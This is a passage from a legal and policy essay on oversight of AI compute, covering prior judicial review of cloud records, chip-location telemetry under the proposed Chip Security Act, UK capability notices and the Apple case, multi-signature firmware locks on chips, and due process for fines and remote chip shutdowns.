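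Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought that random spot checks were needed to make hotels keep accurate registers, and that such limited inspections were reasonable without prior review. The majority answered that police could still make a surprise visit if they first obtained a warrant without telling the owner.

Like the hotel, a cloud provider is a business with a register of its customers. The government might argue that data centres should fall under the looser rules for "closely regulated" industries, but the Court had recognised only four of these, including liquor sales. Even in such an industry, the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

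*Patel* protects the hotel's records from the police, but it gives the guests no right to object. A cloud customer would likewise have to rely on the provider to object.

### Carpenter and Chatrie

In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional right to privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply it to seven days of location records from a phone company. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about someone's life and that phone users do not really choose to share them, so police generally need a warrant to get them.

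The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search for phones that had been near the bank. Google first supplied anonymous location data for 19 users. The police then chose nine of them for a closer look, and finally asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

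On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The five who joined the main opinion held that this was true even though the records covered only two hours. The Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie may still lose, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant.

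The ruling gives fairly strong protection, by analogy, to the content a customer stores in the cloud. The majority compared location histories with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the outcome, would have treated the data as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms called it the user's information. The big cloud providers' terms also leave customers in control of their data.

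The older cases, which the Court did not overrule, probably still govern names and payment details. Workload logs are harder to classify. Justice Alito complained in dissent that the Court had given no clear test for records such as shopping or search histories, and the same uncertainty applies to logs.

The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 already ties the legal process officials must use to the type of record they seek. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. In a criminal investigation, officials can obtain a customer's name, session times and payment source with a subpoena. For most other records about the customer, they need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant. For content, they generally get a warrant, although the statute's text allows a less demanding process in some cases. Congress could write different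 rules for compute monitoring, within constitutional limits.

### When European law requires prior review

The Court of Justice of the European Union has stated more directly when an independent check must come first. Its *Prokuratuur* judgment of 2021 concerned an Estonian woman convicted of offences including thefts of goods worth only a few euros. With a prosecutor's permission, investigators had used records of her phone traffic and location.

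The court held that a judge or an independent administrative body must approve access to data from which officials could draw precise conclusions about someone's private life. This requirement applies even if the data covers a short period or there is little of it. A prosecutor who directs the investigation is not independent enough to give approval. In urgent cases, the review can take place shortly after access. Otherwise, a later court hearing is not enough, because it cannot prevent excessive access. Approval by an export-control agency's own lawyers would not meet this standard either, because they are not independent of the agency.

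*La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21), decided in 2024, involved records that reveal less. A French agency identified people suspected of sharing copyrighted files by asking internet companies who was using an IP address. The court allowed this without prior review, as long as the companies kept identity data strictly separate from other data so that the agency could not draw conclusions about someone's private life.

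The agency sent warnings before it considered referring someone for prosecution. If a person came up again after earlier warnings, officials needed independent approval before linking that person's identity with the titles of the shared works, which might reveal their interests or beliefs. That review could not be fully automated. The court also required an independent body to check the agency's data system regularly.

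Both rulings interpret EU rules on communications services and protect individuals, so they do not directly govern a company that rents chips. But *La Quadrature du Net* suggests that identity lookups should need approval once officials combine them with more revealing records. If an agency looked up the same cloud customer every week and added each result to a file of usage logs, it could learn much more than it would from a single lookup.

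### Lu's line between usage figures and content

Lu argues that governments may require providers to report objective figures, such as how much computing power a customer used or how long a training run lasted. Providers already collect these figures for their own purposes, so customers can hardly expect to keep them from the provider. Lu raises two constitutional objections to requiring more than this.

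The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. Several appeals courts have applied this rule to companies that look for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required them to report what they found but not to search. A law that forced cloud providers to search training data could make them agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply.

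Lu compares encryption to a lock on a container. Kerr argued in 2001 that it is more like a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect. *Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, supports the article's conclusion about stored files but did not involve encryption.

The second objection is that the First Amendment limits when the government can compel speech. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts. But whether a customer's model could help hackers is partly a matter of opinion, so a duty to report on it might face a stricter test. Lu also thinks that forcing a provider to write a decryption tool would be compelled speech, because the code would contradict the provider's public promises about privacy.

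This last argument is weaker. Courts have protected encryption code mainly where academics published it to share ideas, whereas a decryption tool exists to open files. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. A better objection is that a tool built to read one customer's files could put many other customers at risk. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses addresses the same concern.

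Lu's distinction works well for a monthly total and for a set of model weights, but less well for workload logs, which Lu groups with billing records. A detailed log is objective and contains no customer files, but several months of entries could show when a developer changed its methods, how often its training runs failed and when its next model might be ready. A competitor would value that information. It is unclear whether judges would treat a company's research schedule like a person's movements, and legislators would do better to set a rule for logs than to wait for the courts to decide.

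Foreign customers, the main target of the 2024 proposal, may also fall outside the Fourth Amendment. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company with no real presence in the United States might therefore be unable to invoke the amendment. An American provider could still object to a demand for its own records, as the hotel owners did.

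Lu's argument is also about what the Constitution permits, not which form of oversight is best. Even if officials need no warrant for usage figures, a statute can require them to log each request and let an independent body inspect the log.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a company in Singapore has rented 25,000 chips from an American cloud provider for 60 days. An export-control agency suspects that the company is a front for a Chinese developer, which a hypothetical law bars from renting such chips.

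The agency begins with identity records. An official issues a subpoena for the customer's name and payment source, and logs the reason. The provider can object before it faces any penalty, but does not. The records show that the Chinese developer's parent company is paying the bill.

Next, the agency asks for billing records, which show 36 million chip-hours. If each chip can carry out 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the most the customer could have done in 60 days is

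25,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

That exceeds 10<sup>26</sup>, the level above which Order 14110 required developers to report their training plans. But training rarely uses chips at full capacity. At 40% use, the total would be about 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The customer would have crossed 10<sup>26</sup> only if average use had been above 77%, and the bill does not show average use.

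Workload logs might show how the chips were used. The agency takes the payment trail and the bill to a judge, who can assess whether they justify looking further. The judge can let the agency see only figures on chip use for the 60 days in question, excluding individual employees' log-ins.

The agency may also want the model's weights, to find out what the model can do. It would need probable cause to believe that the weights contain evidence of a violation. Here the rental itself is illegal, so the payment and billing records may already prove the case. Even with a warrant for the weights, the provider might have only encrypted files to hand over.

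A judge should rule separately on the logs and the content. In *Chatrie*, one warrant covered all three steps and largely let the police choose which users to examine more closely. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that the police first sought the additional data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

### Is prior review too slow?

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, their speed and the share of capacity in use. For 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the chips in the example, at 40% use,

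10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (25,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

More chips or faster ones shorten this considerably. The table keeps the total and the 40% use fixed, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Chips | Operations per second, per chip | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 116 days |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 46 days |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 29 days |
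| 100,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 28 hours |

The Dutch approval committee decides nearly all its requests within a week. If a judge took a week each to approve access to the logs and then the content, the two approvals would take 12% of the 116-day run. The 12-day run would end before the second approval, and the 28-hour run would end before most agencies had finished writing the first application.

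The claim that prior review is too slow is therefore plausible if officials need to act during a short run, but much weaker if they only want to read records, because a provider can keep those after the run ends. The Stored Communications Act requires a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days at the government's request, and for another 90 if the government asks again. The government cannot see the records until it obtains the necessary legal authority, much as an officer can guard a hotel register until the hearing.

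Preservation helps only if the records exist, so a compute law would have to specify which logs providers keep and for how long. In the rare cases when officials must see logs during a run, the law could allow immediate access, followed by an independent ruling within a day or two. The agency would have to delete the logs if the ruling went against it.

### Approving each request or auditing a sample

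An agency that checks many chip owners might make 100,000 identity lookups a year. If an independent official spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours a year, which is a full-time workload for roughly ten people. The British office that handles communications data authorizes more than three times as many requests, so volume alone does not rule out independent approval of each lookup.

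Officials could instead look up records freely, with every lookup logged and a random sample checked by auditors. Checking 5% of the lookups for half an hour each would take 2,500 hours, or about one and a half staff. The earlier cost comparison also favoured a later check for a single lookup.

Random sampling is more likely to catch habitual misuse than a single abuse. If auditors recognise every improper lookup they examine, a 5% sample has a 5% chance of catching an official who makes one improper lookup and a 92% chance of catching one who makes 50 (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). With a 1% sample, the chances fall to 1% and about 40%. Auditors can improve these chances by also selecting suspicious cases, such as repeated searches for a company unconnected to any open investigation.

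After-the-fact review is acceptable for identity records if one improper lookup does limited damage, but it is not acceptable for weights. A single copy in the wrong hands could destroy most of the value of a developer's work, and an audit months later could not restore it. Requests for content should also be much rarer than identity lookups, so a judge could consider each one. Judges might cope even if these requests were fairly common. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, although the Virginia warrant suggests that some got little scrutiny.

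Billing totals could follow the same rule as identity records, but officials would need approval for continuous updates on one customer. For detailed logs, requiring approval of each request seems safer. Judges could handle these requests, as the surveillance court did with individual phone-record searches, if officials first used identity and billing records to narrow their suspicions.

An audit also depends on what the log contains. The US company-ownership registry let federal agencies search if they recorded a reason, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from a reason such as "national security". Each log entry should identify the investigation, the facts behind the request and every record the official opened.

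Notifying the customer of the request also matters, because a company that knows officials read its logs can complain, and its complaint may reveal a mistake that no sample would have caught. Immediate notice could ruin a smuggling investigation, but a law could require notice once that danger has passed and a judge's approval for any further delay. Without such a rule, the Stored Communications Act generally lets officials obtain customer records without telling the customer, and a court can also bar the provider from telling the customer.

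Until then, only the provider can object on the customer's behalf. Google did so in the Virginia case, and its objection spared ten users further scrutiny. AI developers who rent chips may not be able to rely on the same help, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google also build AI models and may be competing with the customer whose records the government wants.

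## Changing what chips and data centres must report

A request for cloud records concerns a particular customer, so a judge or an auditor has something specific to examine. Once chips or data centres send telemetry automatically, no request is needed, and a government can learn more about every owner at once by changing the rule on what the telemetry must include.

What chips and data centres must report can change in three ways. An agency can issue a new regulation, which the public can read. A government can secretly order one company to keep or build a capability. Or a chipmaker can change what its chips report by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device.

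Even a public regulation can take effect before outsiders have commented on it, as the November 2026 rule did. The comment period on the AI Diffusion Rule closed four months after the rule took effect, on the same day companies generally had to start complying, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

### From a country to a street address

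Suppose a law requires exported AI chips to confirm once a month which country they are in, and each data centre to report how much computing it did that month. A data centre in Malaysia has 25,000 of these chips. Officials receive monthly confirmation that the chips are still in Malaysia, along with 12 workload totals a year.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how fast it answers a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel there and back, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometres away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China but does not identify the town.

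If the agency changed the rule to require each chip's coordinates instead of its country, it would get a map of every site that holds the chips. If it also required a reading from each chip every minute instead of a monthly total, the Malaysian data centre would go from sending 12 totals a year to sending about 13 billion readings (25,000 chips × 525,600 minutes). Those readings could reveal as much about a developer's research as a cloud provider's detailed logs. An agency might need a judge's approval to see the logs, but it would receive the readings automatically. Similarly, the FBI's filtering tools let staff reach Americans' messages without running what the FBI treated as a new search.

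Even if the rule stayed the same, the agency could make the location more precise by putting more servers near the data centre. The distance limits would then overlap in a smaller area, perhaps a single city.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some safeguard that shows whether they have gone to China or another restricted country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

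The revised text of June 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the safeguard, with options including periodic inspections, a reliable company's statement that none of its chips are missing, and signal checks like the one above. Signal checks could locate each chip several times a day, while a company's statement need not give any chip's position. The semiconductor industry's association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America.

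The department would have to tell Congress within 210 days which safeguards it planned to propose, before the public consultation on a draft rule. The final rule could require a report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country. Companies would get a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault before they had to report it.

Reporting only failed checks protects most chip owners. If one check in a thousand failed among a million chips, BIS would receive 1,000 reports and learn nothing from the checks on the other 999,000. A small edit requiring companies to report every result would give BIS the locations of all one million chips. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill's separate clause on keeping a record of chips does not define how precise a "location" may be.

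The department could also expand the scheme later. Within two years of the bill becoming law, and then annually for three years, it would have to assess possible improvements, which it could then require companies to adopt. The assessments would cover ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use" of chips. An official could plausibly argue that detecting unauthorized use requires workload data, which would go well beyond the bill's original concern with location.

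The bill requires public consultation on these improvements and a report to Congress. It also directs the department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. But it does not repeat the requirement for a draft rule and a final rule, and no independent body has to approve anything. It also does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location checks. Companies might therefore use software for the checks, which they could later change without touching the chips.

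Independent approval would lengthen a schedule that some supporters of tracking already find too slow. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues that the deadlines are far too long and that inspections should come with little or no notice.

By December 5, 2026, the bill had not become law, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. A House committee had approved it by voice vote in March, according to Bloomberg Government. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators would include it and two other chip bills in a package of changes to their defence bill. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

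### Secret notices to companies

The British system requires independent approval but keeps the change secret. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which may require it to remain able to remove encryption it has applied itself. The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users affected. A judicial commissioner then reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate.

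The company may not reveal the notice without permission. It can ask the Home Secretary to reconsider, which brings in a board of technical experts and a commissioner. The Home Secretary can then keep the notice only if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves. As with Australia's notices, officials still need separate legal authority to obtain anyone's data.

In 2024, Parliament added notification notices, which require a company to warn the Home Secretary before it makes specified changes that could reduce its ability to help. The Home Secretary can issue one without a commissioner's approval. The notice gives officials time to prepare a capability notice, but does not itself let the government forbid the change. For example, if a cloud provider planned to encrypt its workload figures so that it could no longer read them, the government could learn of the plan in time to intervene.

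Both powers apply to telecommunications and postal operators, which are defined broadly enough to include many cloud services but probably not a company that only makes chips. A similar American law would face the constitutional objections to forced decryption that Lu raised.

#### The Apple dispute

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read most of what they store there. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February 2025, after receiving a capability notice. The notice was officially secret, but the *Washington Post* had reported it.

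Apple challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, according to the judges in the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In April 2025, the tribunal let the public learn that Apple was suing the Home Secretary and which power the case concerned. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought a separate claim.

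In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the British government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a capability notice. The government had argued that confirming the notice would damage national security, but the judges disagreed, saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents are still secret, and the tribunal has not ruled on whether it is lawful, a question it will probably hear in the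 first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn on the setting as of November 21, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

If the government followed the Act, a commissioner approved the notice before Apple received it. The public cannot see the reasons for that approval, and the official confirmation came 21 months after Apple withdrew the setting. The later review has been slow partly because the parties first had to argue over secrecy. The tribunal held part of its September 2026 hearing without the campaigners and another part without Apple as well. A lawyer instructed by the tribunal argued for their interests while they were absent.

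The secrecy also restricted oversight abroad. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American Vice President and Attorney General but prohibited it from discussing the matter further with Congress. A government that secretly changed what a global cloud company reported could similarly prevent legislators in other countries from learning how the change affected their citizens.

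*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep the ability to help investigators. Andrew Dwyer, a lecturer in information security, argued that a notice that could take encryption away from millions of people should not be kept secret like a live operation. His distinction applies well to telemetry. A smuggler who learns that officials are watching a particular warehouse can move the chips, but a published rule that all chips report their country does not reveal an investigation.

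### Updates that need several signatures

British law forbids a minister to issue a capability notice without a commissioner's approval, but a company could still obey an unapproved notice. A technical lock in a chip could make an unapproved change impossible to install. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes such a lock for international agreements on AI. The overview paper in the same series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), lists checks on chips' location and workloads among the possible uses.

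In their design, each AI chip has a "guarantee processor", a small security chip that can enforce rules and prove what the AI chip has done. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. During assembly, the manufacturer loads the guarantee processor with the public keys of everyone who must approve changes. Each approver keeps a matching private key. A change would then go through three steps:

1. The developers write new firmware and send it to the approvers.
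2. Each approver who agrees uses the private key to produce a digital signature, a number that depends on the exact contents of the firmware.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against its stored public keys. If one is missing, or if anyone has altered the firmware since the approvers signed it, the processor refuses to install it.

Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states, all of which must sign. A government that wanted live workload data from every chip would therefore have to persuade its rivals. This is technically prior authorization, but the approvers are interested parties, not an independent body. A national version could give one key each to the regulator, the chipmaker and a judicial commissioner, though this extrapolates from their proposal.

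#### Who could block an update

If every approver must sign new firmware, any one of them can block it. Each version would expire after, say, three months, to force owners to install the latest rules, and the chips would lock if the approvers could not agree on a replacement. A state could therefore demand concessions in return for its signature, especially if it had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips.

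Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version. If any one approver can do this, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two out of three must agree, any two can shut down the third's chips by refusing to extend it. The proposed defences include making chips prove which version they run and storing the approvers' keys in devices that cannot sign two conflicting versions.

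The approvers could also vote. If a change needs k votes out of n, a state can block it alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. For example, if a change needs five of seven votes, a state needs three to block it. A state with one vote could have to follow reporting rules that its rivals designed, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on something close to a veto.

Expiry would do less damage if chips fell back on a basic set of rules that always allowed small computations. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but consider it too difficult for early versions. They also discuss a "ratchet", under which later rules could only be more permissive. Owners would know that no update could make their chips start "phoning home", but owners could also refuse an update that closed a security hole.

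#### Who could capture the process

Relying on the lock means trusting the people who design and build it. A designer could hide a weakness that lets one government bypass the signatures, and a factory could install altered processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished devices. If the tests always detect tampering, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>), but only about a 1% chance if ten are altered, and someone trying to steal a model might need only one.

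A government could also take control of the approvers. If the regulator, the chipmaker and the commissioner were all in one country, its legislature could order all three to sign, perhaps in secret. Spreading the keys across several countries makes this harder, but gives foreign governments a say in domestic regulation.

An update might also change who must approve the next one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for updates that modify the rules for accepting later updates. Approvers who overlooked such a change in a long firmware file could lose their veto. They would therefore need engineers who could read the code and confirm that it matched the file they were signing.

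Signatures also control only what happens on the chip. In the Malaysian example, the agency could narrow a chip's location by adding servers nearby, without changing the chip's firmware. The law would still have to limit what the agency did with its servers and the data they received.

### Approving every change or only some

Requiring approval for every change avoids having to decide which changes matter. An agency cannot hide new reporting in a routine update if an outsider examines every update.

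Requiring prior approval for changes to regulations would not be much work. BIS issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) in January 2026 and its rule on remote access to chips that November, and an approver could easily examine a few such rules a year. Requiring it for firmware updates would take more work and delay security fixes. As an invented example, suppose a chip receives 24 updates a year, of which 12 close security holes and two increase what it reports. If approval takes a week, as it usually does in the Netherlands, the security holes stay open for a total of 84 extra days a year. The approver also has to read 22 updates that do not affect anyone's privacy, and may become less attentive to the two that do.

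Requiring approval only for changes that widen collection avoids most of this delay. British law has a similar rule. If the Home Secretary varies a capability notice to add requirements, a commissioner must generally approve the variation, but other variations do not need approval.

The agency might label a change as routine when it actually expands what must be reported. A law could guard against this by requiring the agency to file every change with the overseer before release. The overseer's engineers would have two working days to object and could later audit the changes they had let through. The agency would have to reverse any mislabelled change and delete the extra data.

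Urgent security fixes could go out immediately, with review within a few days, as long as they did not increase what chips reported. The chip could help enforce this condition. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows different types of update to need different approvers. The list of reportable data could sit in a separate file that could be changed only with a commissioner's signature, and the guarantee processor could block any report that did not match the list. Updates to this blocking mechanism would also need the commissioner's signature. The chipmaker could then fix other security holes quickly without being able to add a new kind of report.

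### A test for widening

An approver could tell the two kinds of change apart by checking whether officials could work out the new report from the one they are already entitled to receive. If so, the change gives them nothing new; otherwise, it widens collection and needs prior approval. The comparison has to cover the report's contents, who receives the data, how soon they receive it, how long they keep it and what they may use it for.

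The table applies this test to changes in the Malaysian example and to some harder cases.

| Change | Could officials work out the new report from the old one? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates instead of country | No | Approval first |
| Each chip's workload every minute instead of a monthly total for the site | No | Approval first |
| Quarterly totals instead of monthly ones | Yes | Later review |
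| "In a permitted country: yes or no" instead of the country's name | Yes | Later review |
| Every check result instead of failures only | No | Approval first |
| The same report, but also sent to the tax authority | No, because the tax authority had no report before | Approval first |
| A security fix that leaves reports unchanged | Yes | Immediate release, then review |
| A security fix that also adds tampering alerts | No | Immediate release of the fix; approval first for the alerts |

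The approver should compare the new report with what the rule allows officials to receive, not with what they have received so far. Otherwise, fixing chips that had reported the wrong country would count as widening what officials may collect. Exchanging one kind of data for another would still need approval. For example, an agency that collected a chip's coordinates once a year instead of its country every month would receive fewer reports but would learn where in the country the chip was.

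Some changes would pass the test but still need approval. One is a change in who must sign later updates, because it would remove an important safeguard without changing the next report. The extra servers near the data centre are a less obvious case. Officials learn nothing new from them if they receive only the country's name, but if they also receive the response times, they can calculate a more precise location. The approved rule would therefore have to specify whether officials may receive those times.

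Under this test, even a trivial addition, such as a field for the firmware's version number, would need approval. A commissioner could approve harmless fields as a category in advance, as British commissioners do with less private datasets. The test also misses changes outside the reporting system. If the agency bought electricity records for the same data centres, it might combine them with the old monthly totals to infer when each training run took place, even though the chips' reports had not changed. Catching that would require a periodic review of what officials can learn from the data.

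## Penalties, stop orders and remote shutdown

An agency may conclude from telemetry or cloud records that a company has broken the rules or is about to do something dangerous. Its response can range from causing the company some embarrassment to taking away all its chips. If the agency is wrong, a later ruling can repair only some of these harms.

### How far each measure can be undone

The table ranks five enforcement actions, starting with the easiest to undo.

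| Action | What a later ruling can restore | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The company's clean record | Some reputation, if the warning was public |
| Fine | The money, with interest | Legal costs and the use of the money in the meantime |
| Licence denial | The right to buy or sell | Customers who went elsewhere |
| Order to halt a training run | The right to resume | Time, and perhaps a lead over competitors |
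| Remote disabling of chips | Access to the chips, if the lock is temporary | Whatever the chips were doing, and the chips themselves if the lock is permanent |

The order is approximate. A fine that bankrupts a small cloud provider does more lasting damage than a one-day halt at a large one.

Lost sales can be hard to recover even when the government quickly reverses a restriction. In April 2025, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the US government said it would grant licences, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

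Developers can usually resume a halted training run from its latest checkpoint, one of the copies of the partly trained model that they save regularly. The main losses are time and idle equipment. If 25,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each (an invented price), 45 idle days cost 25,000 × $2 × 24 × 45 = $54 million. The delay could cost much more if a competitor releases a similar model first.

Remote disabling is still hypothetical, though chips that accept only signed firmware could make it possible. A company can ask a judge to suspend a written order, but a remote command would take effect before anyone could object. It might also cut off innocent customers in the same data centre. Nvidia argued in August 2025 against building "kill switches" into chips, partly because hackers could learn to use them.

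### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", and companies have this protection too. The leading test of how much process someone is due, and when, comes from a case about disability benefits.

In 1972, officials reviewed George Eldridge's file, decided that he was no longer disabled and stopped his payments. He had been able to respond in writing, but he could get a full hearing only after the payments ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that this was enough. It weighed three factors:

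1. the private interest that the government's action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge would receive back pay if he won, the decision rested mainly on doctors' reports, and a hearing before every cut-off would have been expensive. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that back pay might come too late, since Eldridge's family had already lost its home to foreclosure.

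Suppose an agency wants to fine a company for selling chips to a smuggler. The company would mostly lose money, which a court could order the government to repay. But any mistakes would probably be about past events, such as who bought which chips, and the company may have records that correct them. The government also loses almost nothing by waiting, because the sale has already happened. The test therefore favours a hearing before the fine.

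A company has more at stake in a shutdown, and some of its losses can't be reversed. The risk of error is also greater if officials have to predict what a model will do. These two factors favour a hearing before the shutdown. But the government may need to prevent a disaster within hours, and then its interest, the third factor, can outweigh the other two.

The Supreme Court has let officials act first in emergencies if a hearing follows soon enough. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days of asking. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after a horse tested positive for a drug. The Court held that the state could suspend him without a prior hearing, but it found the law unconstitutional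 as applied because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

The Court accepted a longer delay in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), where a suspended bank president might have waited 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already indicted the banker, so an independent body had found probable cause before the regulator acted. By inference, a judge's quick approval of a shutdown could justify a somewhat longer wait for the full hearing.

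### Fines and the right to a jury

A fine raises a separate constitutional question, which is whether the accused is entitled to a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, used to impose many penalties through its own judges. One of them found that the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy had misled investors, and the SEC imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury, because a penalty meant to punish is the kind of remedy that courts of law historically ordered and the SEC's fraud charge closely resembled an old common-law claim.

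The ruling preserved an exception under which agencies can still impose fines. It covers "public rights", areas such as immigration and customs in which Congress has long let officials decide disputes. Export-control fines may fall within the exception because they concern foreign trade. A fine for breaking a new rule on domestic training runs would be harder to fit into it.

Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about the Federal Communications Commission's fines on phone companies for mishandling customers' location data. One court threw out AT&T's $57 million fine under *Jarkesy*. Two others upheld fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, reasoning that a company could refuse to pay, wait for the government to sue and get a jury trial then. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. A compute law could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to sue in an ordinary court for any fine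 from the start.

*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) also helps defendants in such suits. The Supreme Court held that, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, a trial court in an enforcement case must decide for itself whether the agency has read the law correctly.

The right to a jury generally does not cover orders to stop doing something, which historically came from courts that sat without juries. A company could therefore have a right to a jury over a $300,000 penalty but not over an order that idles a billion dollars' worth of chips. To challenge that order, it would have to rely on due process and whatever protections Congress wrote into the statute.

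### How export-control officials act first

The Bureau of Industry and Security can already act against a company without hearing from it, by issuing a temporary denial order. The order bars the company from any dealings in goods under US export control, and bars others from supplying it with them. An order against a data centre operator would cut off replacement chips, spare parts and technical support, but would not switch off the chips it already has.

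The bureau's enforcement staff ask the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for the order. They must show that it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. "Imminent" can mean that the violation is about to happen or that it is very likely. The order can last up to 180 days, and the Assistant Secretary can renew it, in some cases for a year at a time.

The target can appeal as soon as it learns of the order. An administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the executive branch, has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary who heads the bureau then has five more to make it. That is reasonably quick, but officials of the same department both issue the order and decide the appeal. A "temporary" order can also last for years. The bureau issued one against the Iranian airline Mahan Airways in March 2008 and was still renewing it more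 than 15 years later.

Licence applicants are in a better position. If the bureau intends to refuse a licence, it normally tells the applicant and gives them 20 days to respond. After a refusal, the applicant has 45 days to appeal within the department.

Outside review is weak in both cases. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions the department makes under it from the general statute that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but those claims are hard to win. If a compute law borrowed export-control procedures unchanged, a company could lose access to chips for months without any court considering whether the facts supported the decision.

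### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a fuller right to be heard. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can also require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

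A developer that does not cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

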